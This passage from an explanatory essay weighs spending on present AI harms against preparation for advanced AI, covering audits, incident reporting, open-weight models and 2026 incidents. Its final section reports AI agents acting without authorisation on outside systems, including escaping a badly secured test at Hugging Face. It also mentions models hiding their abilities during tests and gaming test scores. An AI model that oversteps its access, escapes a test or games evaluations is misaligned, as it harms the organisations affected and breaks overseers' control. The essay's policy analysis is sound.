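| $90 million | $10 million | 316.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 282.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The best division gives present problems 90% of the money. A government that now gives them 99% should spend its next million on preparation, where it would do almost three times as much good. Someone can therefore believe that present problems matter far more and still want more money for preparation. In the bottom row, preparation already has too much, so the next million should go to present problems.

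The result depends on how effective early spending on preparation is. If it were only a tenth as effective, the second million would add 0.4 units instead of 4.1, and the government should spend that million on present problems, where it would add 1.5. Uncertainty about the share of harm prevented also made the original programme hard to judge.

The case also depends on which problem people are neglecting, and that can change. In 2016, Crawford already thought the singularity was receiving too much money and attention. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety research now concentrates on what models could do, and that very little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use them. If they are right, the next dollar for AI research should go to studying how attackers use models.

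### Measures that serve both aims

In the examples so far, every dollar goes to one cause or the other. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the two causes are connected, because "decisions people face in the future might be heavily constrained by decisions made now" (quoted by Price). A government that lets officials use software nobody is allowed to inspect will find it harder to demand inspection when the software is more powerful.

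Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several differences. A problem may involve today's systems or much more advanced ones, its effects may be immediate or lasting, the evidence may be firm or speculative, and the harm may be ordinary or extreme. A problem can be near-term in one of these respects and long-term in another. Mass surveillance, for example, uses existing technology, but a government that used it to make itself impossible to remove would cause extreme and lasting harm.

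*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives such cases more attention and argues that present systems could make disasters from other causes more likely. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan add that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

Audits, for example, can serve both aims. An outside examiner might check whether hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, or whether a new model hides its abilities during tests. Both checks require a legal right of access, independence from the company and protection for employees who report problems. But the checks have little in common, so a law that requires an "audit" and doesn't specify what the auditor must look for could serve only one of the aims.

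Incident reporting is similar, because a report about a fault that harms people now may also warn of a worse failure in later systems. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made such reporting compulsory by July 2025, and that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals. A system that relies on companies to report their own accidents will probably miss discrimination, which may become visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions.

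Narayanan and Kapoor call measures like these "no regret" policies because they help whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Their list also includes early-warning systems, technical experts in government, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues want many of the same measures to prepare for an intelligence explosion, so people who disagree about how advanced AI will be by 2040 can still support funding the measures the two lists share.

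### Where the aims conflict

Some measures help one cause but set back the other. The clearest conflict is over *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they spread power and let more people study AI and defend against attacks. Someone who fears superintelligence may want only a few closely watched companies to have the most capable models, since nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Restricting access would strengthen the companies whose power Gebru and her colleagues wanted to limit.

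A similar conflict arises over what models should refuse to do. A model that won't look for weaknesses in software is less useful to criminals, but also to a hospital that needs to find its own weaknesses before criminals do. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, software updates and checks on orders of dangerous biological material, which work against attackers whether or not they use AI.

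They admit that their approach could make a superintelligent machine harder to control, so they recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions delay the spread of new abilities by a few months at most, and they compare this small gain with the lasting powers that governments would need to enforce the restrictions.

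A delay of a few months matters little if progress takes decades. But in the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, the decisive step happens within about a year, so a few months could be much of the time left to respond. People who disagree about these restrictions may therefore agree on how long a delay they would cause, and disagree only about what would happen during that delay.

### AI agents on other people's systems

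In 2026 AI agents acted without authorisation on outside organisations' computer systems. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-known case. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* lists two similar incidents that became public later, one involving the software service RubyGems in May and one involving an Australian government health portal in June.

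These incidents are present problems by the critics' own standards, since they happened, affected real organisations, and would have been less likely with better security. They are also examples of what people preparing for more powerful machines fear, because the systems did things their developers had not authorised. Mother Jones writes that leading models tend to prioritise scoring well on a test over doing what their designers want, and that the Hugging Face attack was a prominent example. A rule that puts present problems first would therefore have to include some work on misaligned AI.

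The incidents also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for calling catastrophic misalignment speculative. They expect organisations to test a system in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that a dangerous system would fail early and its developers would redesign it. But at Hugging Face, the agents did the damage during a test, so testing can protect the public only if the test environment contains the system being tested.

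Yet the case also supports their preferred defences. Good security makes an organisation harder to break into, whether the intruder is a person or a machine. An agent can escape from a badly secured test without being superintelligent or able to improve itself, so these incidents are weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is near. They justify spending on secure testing, monitoring and incident reports, but they don't by themselves justify a worldwide halt to AI development.

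Even incident reporting is not yet reliable. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. If that happened, people worried about security today would lose the same information as people trying to judge how dangerous the next systems will be.
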